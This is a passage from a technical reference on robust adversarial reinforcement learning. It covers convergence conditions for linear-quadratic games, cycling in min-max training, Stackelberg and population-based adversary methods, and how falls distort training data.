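At that gain it pays R_wL² per unit of x², while the protagonist pays Q + R_uK². If the protagonist pays more, the adversary profits from every further step and can raise the total as high as it likes. If the adversary pays more, instability is not worth the price. Taking the square root of the ratio of the two payments gives the condition

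|C|√(Q + R_uK²) / (√R_w (1 − |A − BK|)) < 1.

The left-hand side is the disturbance gain of the closed loop divided by the attenuation level, which is √R_w = 1.44 here.

| K | A − BK | Protagonist pays | \|L\| at the edge | Adversary pays | Gain divided by 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 22.2 | 2.47 | 12.6 | 1.33 |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 31.2 | 5.15 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| −6 | 0 | 37.0 | 6.67 | 92.2 | 0.63 |
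| −6.6 | −0.27 | 44.6 | 4.87 | 49.1 | 0.95 |

Every K between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only those between −6.66 and −4.95 pass the test. That is about 39% of the range, and the share is lower if R_w is smaller. For systems with many state variables, Zhang and colleagues use the bounded real lemma, a standard result of control theory. It turns the test into a search for one matrix that satisfies an inequality, which a computer can do efficiently if the system is known.

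Training without an adversary may already produce a safe starting controller. The best controller for the undisturbed example is K = −5.20, with a ratio of 0.86, so training the protagonist to convergence before adding the adversary would have avoided the failure at K = −4.6. But this does not always work. If √R_w were 1.2, the same controller would fail the test, although others would pass it.

### The double-loop algorithm

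A safe start alone is not enough, since K = −6.6 passes the test and the alternating scheme still fails there. Zhang and colleagues therefore also change the update rule. Their algorithm trains the adversary to its best reply before each single step of the protagonist:

1. Start from a K that satisfies the robust-stability condition.
2. Hold K fixed, start the adversary at L = 0 and update it until it reaches its best reply L(K).
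3. Take one limited step with K against that reply.
4. Return to step 2.

Both players use the natural gradient, which in this setting is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the state correlation matrix. With one state variable and a starting state of x² = 1, that matrix is the number 1/(1 − a²), so the natural gradient removes a factor that would grow without limit near the edge of stability. The protagonist's step becomes

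K_new = K − 2η[(R_u + B²P̃)K − ABP̃], with η ≤ 1 / (2(R_u + B²P̃)).

At K = −6.6, P̃ is 131, so the step size η can be at most 0.018. Taking the largest permitted step each time moves K from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.496, which is the equilibrium to three decimals. The first step goes in the same direction as in the failed run, but it changes the adversary's best reply from L = −2.56 to L = 0.40. Once the protagonist stops overcorrecting, the adversary does more damage by pushing the other way. The alternating scheme kept training the protagonist against the old reply long after it had stopped being the most damaging one.

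The limit on η also keeps the protagonist robustly stabilising. With one state variable the reason is short. Hold P̃ at its present value and consider, for any candidate gain k,

h(k) = Q + R_u k² + (A − Bk)²P̃.

By the Riccati equation, h equals P at the current gain K. The natural-gradient step moves k towards the minimum of h, and the limit on η prevents it from overshooting. The new gain therefore satisfies h(k) < P unless K was already at the minimum. For one state variable, this inequality is the condition the bounded real lemma requires, so the old P certifies that the new controller is robustly stabilising. The worst-case cost also does not rise. In the example, it falls from 54.1 to 35.0 and then to 34.0.

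Zhang and colleagues prove both results for systems of any size. From any robustly stabilising start, with a fixed step size no larger than the limit at that start, K converges to K\* at the rate O(1/N), where N counts the protagonist's steps, so the guaranteed error halves when N doubles. Convergence is usually much faster near the equilibrium. In the example, with the step size fixed at 0.018, K comes within 0.001 of K\* in about a dozen steps. The adversary's inner loop converges faster still, at a linear rate, meaning each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

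Training the adversary to completion before every protagonist update takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also simulated methods that need less. From a robustly stabilising start, a single adversary update per protagonist update worked well, and so did updating both players at once with the same step size. With several adversary updates per round, however, training in some cases failed to converge or produced a protagonist that lost its robustness, even from a robustly stabilising start. They could not say exactly which starting conditions the simultaneous method needs. Their theorem covers only the method that trains the adversary fully each time, and the evidence for the faster methods that most experimenters would use comes from simulations.

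### When the adversary moves slowly instead

The double-loop algorithm moves the protagonist slowly and lets the adversary adapt fully. Bu and colleagues showed that these roles can be reversed. In their leader-follower scheme, the leader takes limited steps, and the follower finds its exact best reply after each one. Either player can lead if the starting policy suits that order and a technical condition at the equilibrium holds. If the leader uses the natural gradient, the scheme converges from any suitable start at a sublinear rate, which becomes linear near the equilibrium. With a quasi-Newton step, which also uses curvature, convergence is quadratic, so once the error is small, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

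With the adversary as leader, the scheme can start from L = 0 under the usual assumptions of one-player control, mainly that the protagonist can stabilise the undisturbed system. The protagonist then starts with the best controller for the undisturbed system and adapts fully each time the adversary grows stronger. In the scalar example, the protagonist starts at K = −5.20. The adversary's first step, at the largest step size that Bu and colleagues allow, takes L from 0 to 0.877, close to the equilibrium value of 0.8834.

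This order replaces the need for a robust start with another difficult requirement. The protagonist, as the follower, must be able to find a stabilising best reply whenever the adversary changes. Tsiamis et al. and Zeng et al. showed that finding any stabilising policy for an unknown unstable system may take a very large number of samples.

Bu and colleagues also removed an assumption from the earlier proof by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019). That proof required Q − R_wL\*² to be positive, so that the credit for the equilibrium disturbance could not exceed the penalty for deviation. Its method also projected the adversary's gain back into a known safe set whenever an update left it. In the scalar example, Q − R_wL\*² is −0.62, so the 2019 guarantee does not apply.

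### Repairing a bad initial policy

If a controller stabilises the undisturbed system but fails the robust-stability test, Zhang and colleagues propose lowering its disturbance gain until it passes, and only then adding the adversary. They change each entry of K slightly up and down, compare the resulting gains and move K in the direction that reduces the gain. This requires a procedure, which they call an oracle, that returns the disturbance gain of any stable loop. Standard software can compute the gain if the system is known, but otherwise an experimenter has to estimate it from data.

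With Zhang and colleagues' step size of 0.007, K moves from −4.6 to the safe range below −4.95 in about 55 steps. They then ran the scheme that gives each player one update in turn, and it converged quickly to the equilibrium. The same repair also worked, with noisy estimates of the slope, on another system where all their schemes had failed to converge.

The gain is awkward to minimise because it has kinks. In the scalar example, the ratio is lowest, at 0.63, when K = −6. The slope jumps from −0.39 to 0.18 there, so the ordinary gradient does not exist. Optimisation theory instead uses Clarke stationary points, where zero lies within the range of nearby slopes, as it does here.

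Zhang and colleagues (2020) left open whether the repair always works. A method that lowers the gain might stop at a local minimum that still fails the test, even though a better controller exists. Guo and Hu, in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (2022), ruled this out for controllers that observe the full state by proving that every Clarke stationary point of the disturbance gain is a global minimum. Goldstein's subgradient method, which combines slopes from a small neighbourhood of the current policy, provably reaches that minimum (*Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, 2022). The method can therefore find a linear full-state controller that passes the test if one exists, provided that it starts from a stabilising policy.

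Many real controllers observe only part of the state, such as angles without velocities. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) address this harder case in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, along with Guo and Hu's question about convergence speed. They prove that, within suitably restricted sets of controllers, a policy that is stationary to within ε has a disturbance gain within a constant times ε of the optimum. This gives a rate of convergence rather than only a guarantee of eventual success. Their method also produces an explicit stabilising controller.

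### From exact gradients to sampled data

The convergence proof of 2020 assumes exact gradients, but a learning system has to estimate them from samples. This is a bigger problem than in one-player control because the cost no longer acts as a barrier, so a noisy step can take the protagonist out of the robustly stabilising set without the cost rising first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that the earlier argument for preserving robustness may leave arbitrarily small margins. Any positive margin is enough when gradients are exact, but tolerating sampling errors requires a margin with a fixed lower limit.

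They proved such a margin for games of finite length and gave the first guarantee that a policy-gradient method solves these games from a finite number of simulated trajectories. Their method keeps the double-loop structure and preserves a certain level of robustness throughout learning. The finite length limits the result, because the state cannot grow forever in a fixed number of steps. However, if disturbances are penalised too lightly, the worst-case cost is unbounded even over a short game.

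Later work reduced the number of samples needed. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates each slope from single cost evaluations and comes within ε of the equilibrium using a number of samples proportional to ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors. With pairs of evaluations, the number falls to ε⁻². The journal version, *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025), achieves ε⁻² with single evaluations, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. For exact gradients, it also improves the O(1/N) rate to linear convergence, and the guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces, which is usually the one an engineer deploys.

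For games without a fixed end, researchers have mostly learned a model of the system as well. In *Provably Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Competitive Linear Quadratic Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the protagonist plans with an optimistic model that fits the data so far. The protagonist's average excess cost against any fixed linear opponent shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T time steps.

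*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) addresses the risk that an estimated model has no stabilising equilibrium. Its method estimates the system from the observed states and both players' inputs, and calculates how far the estimate could be from the true system. It then moves from the last safe model towards the new estimate, stopping before it reaches a model for which the game has no stabilising solution or the safety margins are too small. The players compute their policies from the resulting model and keep them until there is enough new data to justify another update. The total excess cost over T steps grows no faster than √T.

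The guarantee has two demanding conditions. First, the algorithm must start from a model that already satisfies the safety checks, which is another form of the robust start of 2020. Second, both players' inputs must keep varying enough to reveal the effect of each. Wang and colleagues ensure this with added exploration signals and a condition on the adversary's behaviour. An adversary that kept repeating one attack could violate that condition.

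In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, Wu, Zhu and Su (2026) update the two players' gains directly, without estimating the value matrix, the many-variable counterpart of P. They identify the exact condition under which the data uniquely determine the next pair of policies, and show that this condition is the same at every iteration. The method converged in tests on frequency control in a power system, but it too needs a stabilising policy at the start.

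All these guarantees concern linear dynamics, though the theory allows for some nonlinearity because the disturbance w may depend on the state in any way. Zhang and colleagues note that Cw can therefore represent the error from approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one. For a pole near upright, that error is small, and a robustly stabilising linear controller could serve as a safe starting policy. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground, so a single linear approximation covers little of its motion.

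Lee and Lee describe a failure in neural networks much like the one at K = −4.6. An adversary without explicit regularisation can raise the total cost without limit by enlarging its disturbances, and the two policies then fail to converge to a meaningful pair. Their remedy borrows the ratio of cost to disturbance from H-infinity control, but they state that it offers no formal H-infinity guarantee. The ratio measures how the protagonist performs against its current adversary, whereas the robust-stability condition covers every possible disturbance.

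## How two learning players cycle, stall or settle on a poor policy

In the linear example, training failed because the controlled system became unstable. Training can also fail when the system stays stable, because each player is adapting to an opponent that is also adapting. A game in which each player chooses a single number, with no system to control, is enough to show this.

### Circling the equilibrium

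Suppose the protagonist chooses x to make the product xy small, and the adversary chooses y to make it large:

min over x of [ max over y of xy ].

For example, x could be how far a walking robot leans north, and y how hard the wind pushes it north. The cost falls when the robot leans into the wind and rises when it leans with the wind. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the robot stands upright in still air.

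The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per round and is twelve times as large after 500 rounds. The pair spirals outwards even though each player moves in the right direction against the opponent's current choice. Smaller steps only slow the spiral: with η = 0.01, the distance still grows by a factor of 1.28 over 5,000 rounds.

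RARL updates the players in turn, which changes the outcome. If the adversary responds to x_new instead of x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. The players then travel round a closed ellipse about once every 63 rounds and never approach its centre.

The extra-gradient method does converge on this game. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, then goes back and uses that slope for the real step. The table compares the three rules for η = 0.1, starting from x = 1, y = 0. Its figures, like the others for this game and its variants below, were calculated for this reference.

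| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| Both players at once | 12.0 |
| In turn | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.08 |

RARL also gives each player several updates per turn. In this game, N updates against a fixed opponent equal one update N times as large. With η = 0.1 and equal turns, the path stays bounded up to 19 updates per turn, but from 20 onwards the distance generally grows without limit. If each player instead trained to completion within limits of −1 and 1, the pair would jump from corner to corner forever, because of the same repeated best response that made the linear system unstable.

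### Learning from an opponent that has changed

Because the adversary's pushes are part of the protagonist's environment, every adversary update makes the protagonist's earlier data less accurate, a problem called non-stationarity. When the players in the xy game take turns, the protagonist's lean always suits the wind of about 16 rounds earlier, a quarter of a lap. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of RARL's instability to non-stationarity.

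In RARL, the protagonist's data stay accurate during its own turn and go out of date when the adversary's turn begins. Longer turns give the protagonist more data about each adversary, but also move it further towards a policy that suits only that adversary.

Non-stationarity also makes progress hard to measure, because an experimenter who watches only the return during training could mistake part of a cycle for improvement. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a high return may only mean the adversary is weak, and that a low return does not prove it is strong. They therefore chose their training settings by testing policies on robots with altered mass and friction. Huang and colleagues likewise tracked the protagonist's return with the adversary switched off.

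### What theory says about harder games

The product xy is an easy case because it is linear in each variable, and therefore convex in x and concave in y. Algorithms can solve convex-concave games in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the number of digits of accuracy. With neural-network policies, the objective is generally not convex-concave.

Some min-max games have no equilibrium. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example of (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1. The protagonist chooses x to minimise this value and the adversary chooses y to maximise it, so at every pair (x, y) at least one of them can do better by changing its number. They prove that even deciding whether a min-max game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard.

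A weaker goal is to find a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a local solution always exists if δ is small enough compared with ε. In the example, any pair with x = y qualifies, because a move of δ gains the adversary only δ². But a larger move by the adversary can still do the protagonist much more harm. At x = y = 0.5 the cost is 0, but the adversary can raise it to 0.25 by moving to either end.

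Even local solutions are hard to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. They also prove that any algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with at least one of the accuracy 1/ε, the number of variables, and two constants that describe how steeply the objective and its gradient can change.

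Minimising a single function is much easier, since the number of queries needed to find a local minimum grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Each small gradient step lowers the function's value, which cannot fall forever if it has a lower limit. In a game, no such quantity has to fall at every step, so the players can return to where they started, as they do in the xy game.

The 2020 proof relies on constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas adversarial disturbance training usually limits each player separately. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that, with such coupling, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear objectives, the family that includes xy, if the two players have different constraints.

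The case of separate limits remained open until 2026. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) settled it for games in which each variable ranges independently between 0 and 1. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the required accuracy rises only polynomially. They also report a 2026 proof, by two of them, that finding a solution is PPAD-hard. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026) addressed separate limits in only two dimensions, using CLS, a smaller class within PPAD.

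These are worst-case results. The proofs construct objectives that encode hard computational problems, and there is no evidence that a walking robot's return resembles those objectives. The results still rule out an efficient gradient method that works for every smooth game, so any efficient guarantee has to use special structure, such as that of the linear-quadratic game or of Markov games with finitely many states.

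### Settling where there is nothing to find

In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) prove that attractors, sets of points that draw in nearby paths, capture common min-max algorithms with arbitrarily high probability. Some of these attractors contain no stationary point (a point where both players' slopes are zero), so an algorithm caught by one never reaches even a candidate solution. They demonstrate this on two-dimensional problems that are almost bilinear.

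A small addition to the wind game produces such an attractor. Let the cost be

xy + a(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with a small and positive.

With the new term, wind from either side also harms an upright robot, most of all at y = 1 or y = −1. With very small steps, y now follows the van der Pol equation, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation. The only stationary point, x = y = 0, repels the players. From any other start, they end up on the same loop, with both x and y swinging between about −1.15 and 1.15.

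The protagonist leans by 1.15 at the far end of its swing, just as the wind drops to zero, so its cost is 0 and its training score looks excellent. If a = 0.1, a new adversary that blows at strength 1 in the direction of the lean raises the cost to 1.18, compared with 0.025 for an upright robot in the same wind. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar gap when they swapped adversaries between training runs.

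Training can also stop at a bad point. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues give an example in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* where the return is θ²ω² − θω. The protagonist chooses θ to raise the return and the adversary chooses ω to lower it, with both values kept between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, with a return of 0, but the slopes of the return in θ and ω are also both zero wherever θω = 0.5. They prove that if θω starts above 0.5, very small gradient steps end on that curve. The extra-gradient method also ends there, although it solved the xy game.

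Starting from θ = 1 and ω = 1.5, for example, the players stop at about θ = 1.78 and ω = 0.28, with a return of −0.25 (calculated for this reference). The protagonist has stopped at the minimum of its own return, where the slope is zero, so any other θ would give it a higher return at that ω. Newton's method, which also uses curvature, does no better here because it keeps θω at its starting value.

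Kamalaruban and colleagues extend the argument to many parameters by treating each direction in parameter space as a separate two-variable game. Training then succeeds only if it starts close enough to the equilibrium in every direction, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of directions. The parameters of a neural network interact, so this argument is only suggestive for real policies.

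### Learning at different speeds

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that when both players in a zero-sum Markov game run policy gradient methods, their policies converge to a min-max equilibrium, provided that one player learns much more slowly than the other. The paper also proves that this two-timescale rule is necessary. Each player observes the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the opponent's actions. The convergence guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, but it applies to games with finitely many states and actions, not to neural policies for robots with continuous states and actions.

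The wind game shows how unequal learning speeds can help. Suppose the adversary's wind must stay between −1 and 1, the protagonist's step size is α and the adversary's is β. With small steps, the protagonist ends up swinging no further than about √(α/β) from the equilibrium. At equal speeds it can swing by 1, but if the adversary learns a hundred times faster, the protagonist stays within 0.1. The adversary keeps swinging between its limits, which does not matter because only the protagonist will be deployed. If the protagonist instead learns a hundred times faster, it can swing by 10. Without the limit on the wind, simultaneous steps spiral outwards at any ratio of speeds.

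The double-loop algorithm also uses a slow protagonist and a fast adversary in the linear game. On a practical task, though, a fast adversary may stop the protagonist from learning anything. Huang and colleagues gave the adversary three updates for each protagonist update in a simulated highway merge, where the protagonist drives a car off a ramp and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. After around 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and its car just drove to the end of the ramp.

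A three-to-one ratio is far from the separation in the theorem, so the experiment does not contradict the theorem. But Huang and colleagues describe the blocked merge as completely unsolvable. If so, perfect convergence would not have helped either, because even the best policy would have failed against the worst adversary.

### Sampling policies with Langevin dynamics

Kamalaruban and colleagues respond to the stalled games by adding random noise to every update. The protagonist's step becomes

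θ_new = θ + η × (slope in θ) + ε√(2η) × ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and ε sets the amount of noise. The adversary's step is the same with the sign of the slope reversed. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The aim is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player has a distribution over policies instead of a single policy. In each round, both players take several noisy steps against the opponent's fixed parameters and then move part of the way towards the average of the parameters they visited.

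The noise pushes the players off the curve θω = 0.5. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the expected value of θω falls within two steps if the players start anywhere on this curve. At the stopping point above, with η = 0.1 and ε = 1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.481 (calculated from their formula). The theorem shows that the players begin to escape on average, but not that they reach the equilibrium. It also concerns two variables instead of a neural network.

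Kamalaruban and colleagues relied on experiments for robots, combining the method with DDPG, a deterministic actor-critic algorithm, on eight MuJoCo tasks. The simulator executed a mixture of 90% of the protagonist's action and 10% of the adversary's. They trained with five seeds for half a million steps and tuned the exploration noise separately for every method and task. The Langevin version outperformed both alternating gradient steps and a version of extra-gradient on robots with changed mass or friction. It also did well on the inverted pendulum, where an earlier method of the same kind had failed.

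Kamalaruban and colleagues tested a single-player version that kept the Langevin noise but had no adversary. It performed about as well as the two-player version and needed much less computation. It was also at least as robust as the noise-free methods that trained against an adversary. Noise in the parameters may make a policy robust by itself, so these experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from better play in the game.

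### Making the protagonist the leader

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The game (x − y)² has no equilibrium when both players choose at once, but it has a solution if the protagonist leads. The protagonist chooses x = 0.5, and the adversary can then raise (x − y)² to 0.25 at most. Huang and colleagues argue that this order matches practice, because engineers choose a robust policy first and expose it to disturbances afterwards.

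A leader should anticipate the reply when it changes its policy. Let θ be the protagonist's parameters, ψ the adversary's parameters, f the protagonist's return and r(θ) the adversary's best reply. The slope that the leader follows is

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dr/dθ) × ∂f/∂ψ.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the effect on the return of the adversary changing its reply as the protagonist's policy changes. In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes once the adversary has reached its best reply, because a small change in ψ then has no first-order effect on f. This may not hold if the best reply lies on a constraint boundary. The correction therefore matters while the adversary is still learning, or when its reward is not the exact opposite of the protagonist's.

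Huang and colleagues' method, RRL-Stack, uses a reward of the latter kind. The adversary maximises

α × (minus the protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (the best return possible under the adversary's disturbances).

A third policy, the oracle, trains under the same disturbances to estimate the best possible return. Blocking the lane completely now lowers the adversary's reward, because the oracle fails too. In the merging task with α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move to the far left, away from the other car. It handled a range of aggressiveness levels at which both ordinary training and the zero-sum version failed.

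In a second task, a simulated lunar lander whose commands take effect late, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 gave robust policies, while 0.6 and 1 gave policies that were too conservative and 0 gave no robustness. Choosing α automatically during training worked about as well as the best fixed values.

Huang and colleagues also tested the leader's update separately from the new reward. With α fixed at 0.5, they compared this update with alternating updates and with three adversary updates per protagonist update. The leader's update gave steadier training and much less variation between runs. The comparison used five seeds, so it is modest evidence that anticipating the reply helps on its own.

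The method takes a lot of computation because it needs the adversary's matrix of second derivatives, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with three hidden layers of 256 units has roughly 135,000 parameters, so the matrix would have about 18 billion entries (calculated for this reference). Approximations exist, but Huang and colleagues left them to future work. The oracle also has to train to local convergence in every iteration. The theory guarantees convergence only to a local solution, and only if training starts near it and meets regularity conditions that nobody has verified for neural policies.

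*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) offers some support from work on teams of agents. Its method, ERNIE, trains policies against small perturbations, but training was sometimes quite unstable. Making the policy the leader gave smoother training and better results under light perturbations. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also reports that RRL-Stack trains more stably than RARL, but three of the survey's authors helped develop RRL-Stack, so the report is not independent confirmation.

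### Training against several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues use another wind example to explain why a single adversary can leave a policy easy to exploit. A robot walks east while an adversary blows from the north or the south. If the adversary always acts the same way in a given state, the robot learns to cancel that force. Once the adversary is gone, the robot still leans as if the wind were blowing, and it may fall. Adding Gaussian noise to the adversary's actions helps little. Weak noise is easy to cancel and strong noise averages out, so the robot never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

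One method trains the protagonist against a population of adversaries, each with its own randomly initialised network. The protagonist faces a randomly chosen adversary in each episode, and all the policies update at the end of the batch. If the protagonist specialises against one adversary, the others can learn to exploit the weaknesses this creates.

In the wind game with the extra term, a second adversary can stop the cycling. If one adversary blows at 1, the other blows at −1, and the protagonist trains against their average, the average push is zero and the protagonist has no reason to lean. Small deviations then die out, whereas with one adversary they grow into the cycle. When everyone starts near zero, the difference between the two adversaries grows at rate a, twice as fast as the swing of the cycle. But if the players are already cycling and the adversaries are almost identical,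 the adversaries converge on the same behaviour and act as a single adversary, so a population helps only while its members stay different.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies with ten seeds per setting and limited each adversary to a quarter of the protagonist's action range. They then tested the policies, without further training, on eight new tasks for each robot. They created these tasks by taking the highest and lowest friction values from the tests used to choose the training settings and applying them to different combinations of parts in the simulation. The table gives the mean reward. The last column shows policies trained with random variation in mass and friction instead of an adversary.

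| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against three adversaries instead of one raised mean reward by 75% on Hopper but by almost nothing on Ant. Random variation worked best on Hopper and Ant but badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. On Hopper, robustness rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined as the number increased to eleven. The researchers kept total experience fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. They suspect that the protagonist then learns to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but they did not prove this.

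### Concentrating on the worst few

Averaging over a whole population gives weak adversaries as much influence as strong ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, keep ten adversaries but train the protagonist only against the three that currently hurt it most. Each iteration of their method, ROLAH, works as follows:

1. Run the protagonist against all ten adversaries and rank them by its return.
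2. Update only the three that leave it with the lowest return.
3. Run and rank all ten again.
4. Update the protagonist on episodes with the three that are now worst.

Dong and colleagues prove that if the protagonist trained against only the worst adversary in the group, the ideal solution would be the same as if there were just one adversary. Any benefit from the group must therefore come from making that solution easier to find. They instead train against the average of the worst three, which changes the goal slightly, to keep the protagonist from becoming too pessimistic about unlikely conditions.

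Dong and colleagues' argument that a small group of adversaries is enough is less secure. They conclude from one theorem that a set of clearly different adversaries covering all the possibilities to within ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, but the theorem gives only a minimum size, so the set could grow faster. Another theorem concerns adversaries drawn at random. If 5% of possible adversaries were close enough to the worst one, ten draws would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would take 59 draws (calculated for this reference). Neither theorem covers the training that ROLAH also gives its adversaries.

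The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues compared four methods, all using TRPO, with ten seeds. They tested each policy undisturbed, then against a new adversary trained to defeat it. Returns are normalised.

| Task and test | No adversary | One (RARL) | Ten, chosen at random | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
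| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Against new adversaries, ROLAH's return on HalfCheetah was more than twice that of any other method, though its standard deviation was 0.21. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries on Hopper instead of only the worst three, the return against a new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the protagonist did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training. Choosing the worst three takes extra simulation, since every iteration has to run all ten adversaries twice to rank them.

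### Whether more adversaries make training less stable

The published results only partly support Zhai and colleagues' expectation that additional adversaries would make training less stable. Dong and colleagues repeated their comparison with PPO, another policy gradient method, and also tested every policy with random noise in its actions. This gave 18 comparisons between ten randomly chosen adversaries and one. Training with the ten gave a higher mean return in 8 comparisons, a lower one in 9 and a tie in 1 (counted for this reference). Training on the worst three beat a single adversary in 13 comparisons, lost in 2 and tied in 3. How the protagonist uses its adversaries therefore seems to matter more than how many there are.

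A population of adversaries failed most clearly on Walker2d with TRPO, where the undisturbed return was 0.43, compared with 0.84 for a single adversary. With PPO the two returns were almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.91, so the failure depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. It also looks more like settling on a poor policy than like instability, because the standard deviation was 0.02 with the population and 0.43 with a single adversary.

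These experiments measured the policies that training produced, and a policy's final return is a poor guide to how smoothly training went. They also used only walking and hopping robots. Zhai and colleagues saw RARL collapse on the single and double pendulums, where neither Vinitsky and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested populations of adversaries. If one adversary can topple the pole before the protagonist learns to balance it, adding more adversaries of the same strength seems unlikely to help.

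## How a dominant adversary spoils the training data and the value estimates

If the adversary knocks a walking robot over in every episode, the protagonist's data show almost nothing but falling and lying on the ground. Wu and colleagues blame such data for part of RARL's instability. They also argue that the adversary makes the protagonist's critics' outputs differ, which distorts its estimates of future return.

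### What a fall does to the data

If the adversary pushes a walker's foot and the robot falls after 50 steps, the data the protagonist collects next depends on whether the simulator ends the episode at a fall. In the walker task of *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), the episode ends when the body drops too low. If the adversary keeps toppling the robot in later episodes, the batch fills with copies of the first 50 steps. The tasks in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) do not end at a fall. In a 500-step episode of this kind, a robot that falls after 50 steps and cannot get up spends the remaining 90% on the ground.

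*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded human motions, compared ending episodes at a fall with letting them continue, without an adversary in either case. When episodes continued, failed attempts to get up dominated the early data, and the networks used much of their capacity to model them. On a scale from 0 to 1, ending episodes at a fall raised the final score from 0.38 to 0.79 for a backflip and from 0.36 to 0.85 for a spinning kick, but made almost no difference for walking (0.97 and 0.98). Cleaner data may not explain the whole gain, because ending the episode also removes all further reward, which strengthens the incentive to avoid falling. Most of these scores come from a single training run. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) still ends episodes early to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data for its simulated animals.

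Bad data last longer in some algorithms than in others. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, which collects new episodes for each update. Wu and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and reuses it. With their settings, the protagonist collects at most about 500,000 transitions in its own turns, while the buffer holds a million (calculated for this reference), so falls from the first iteration stay in the buffer until training ends. The buffer also mixes transitions from every past version of the adversary, so the same action in the same state can have very different recorded outcomes.

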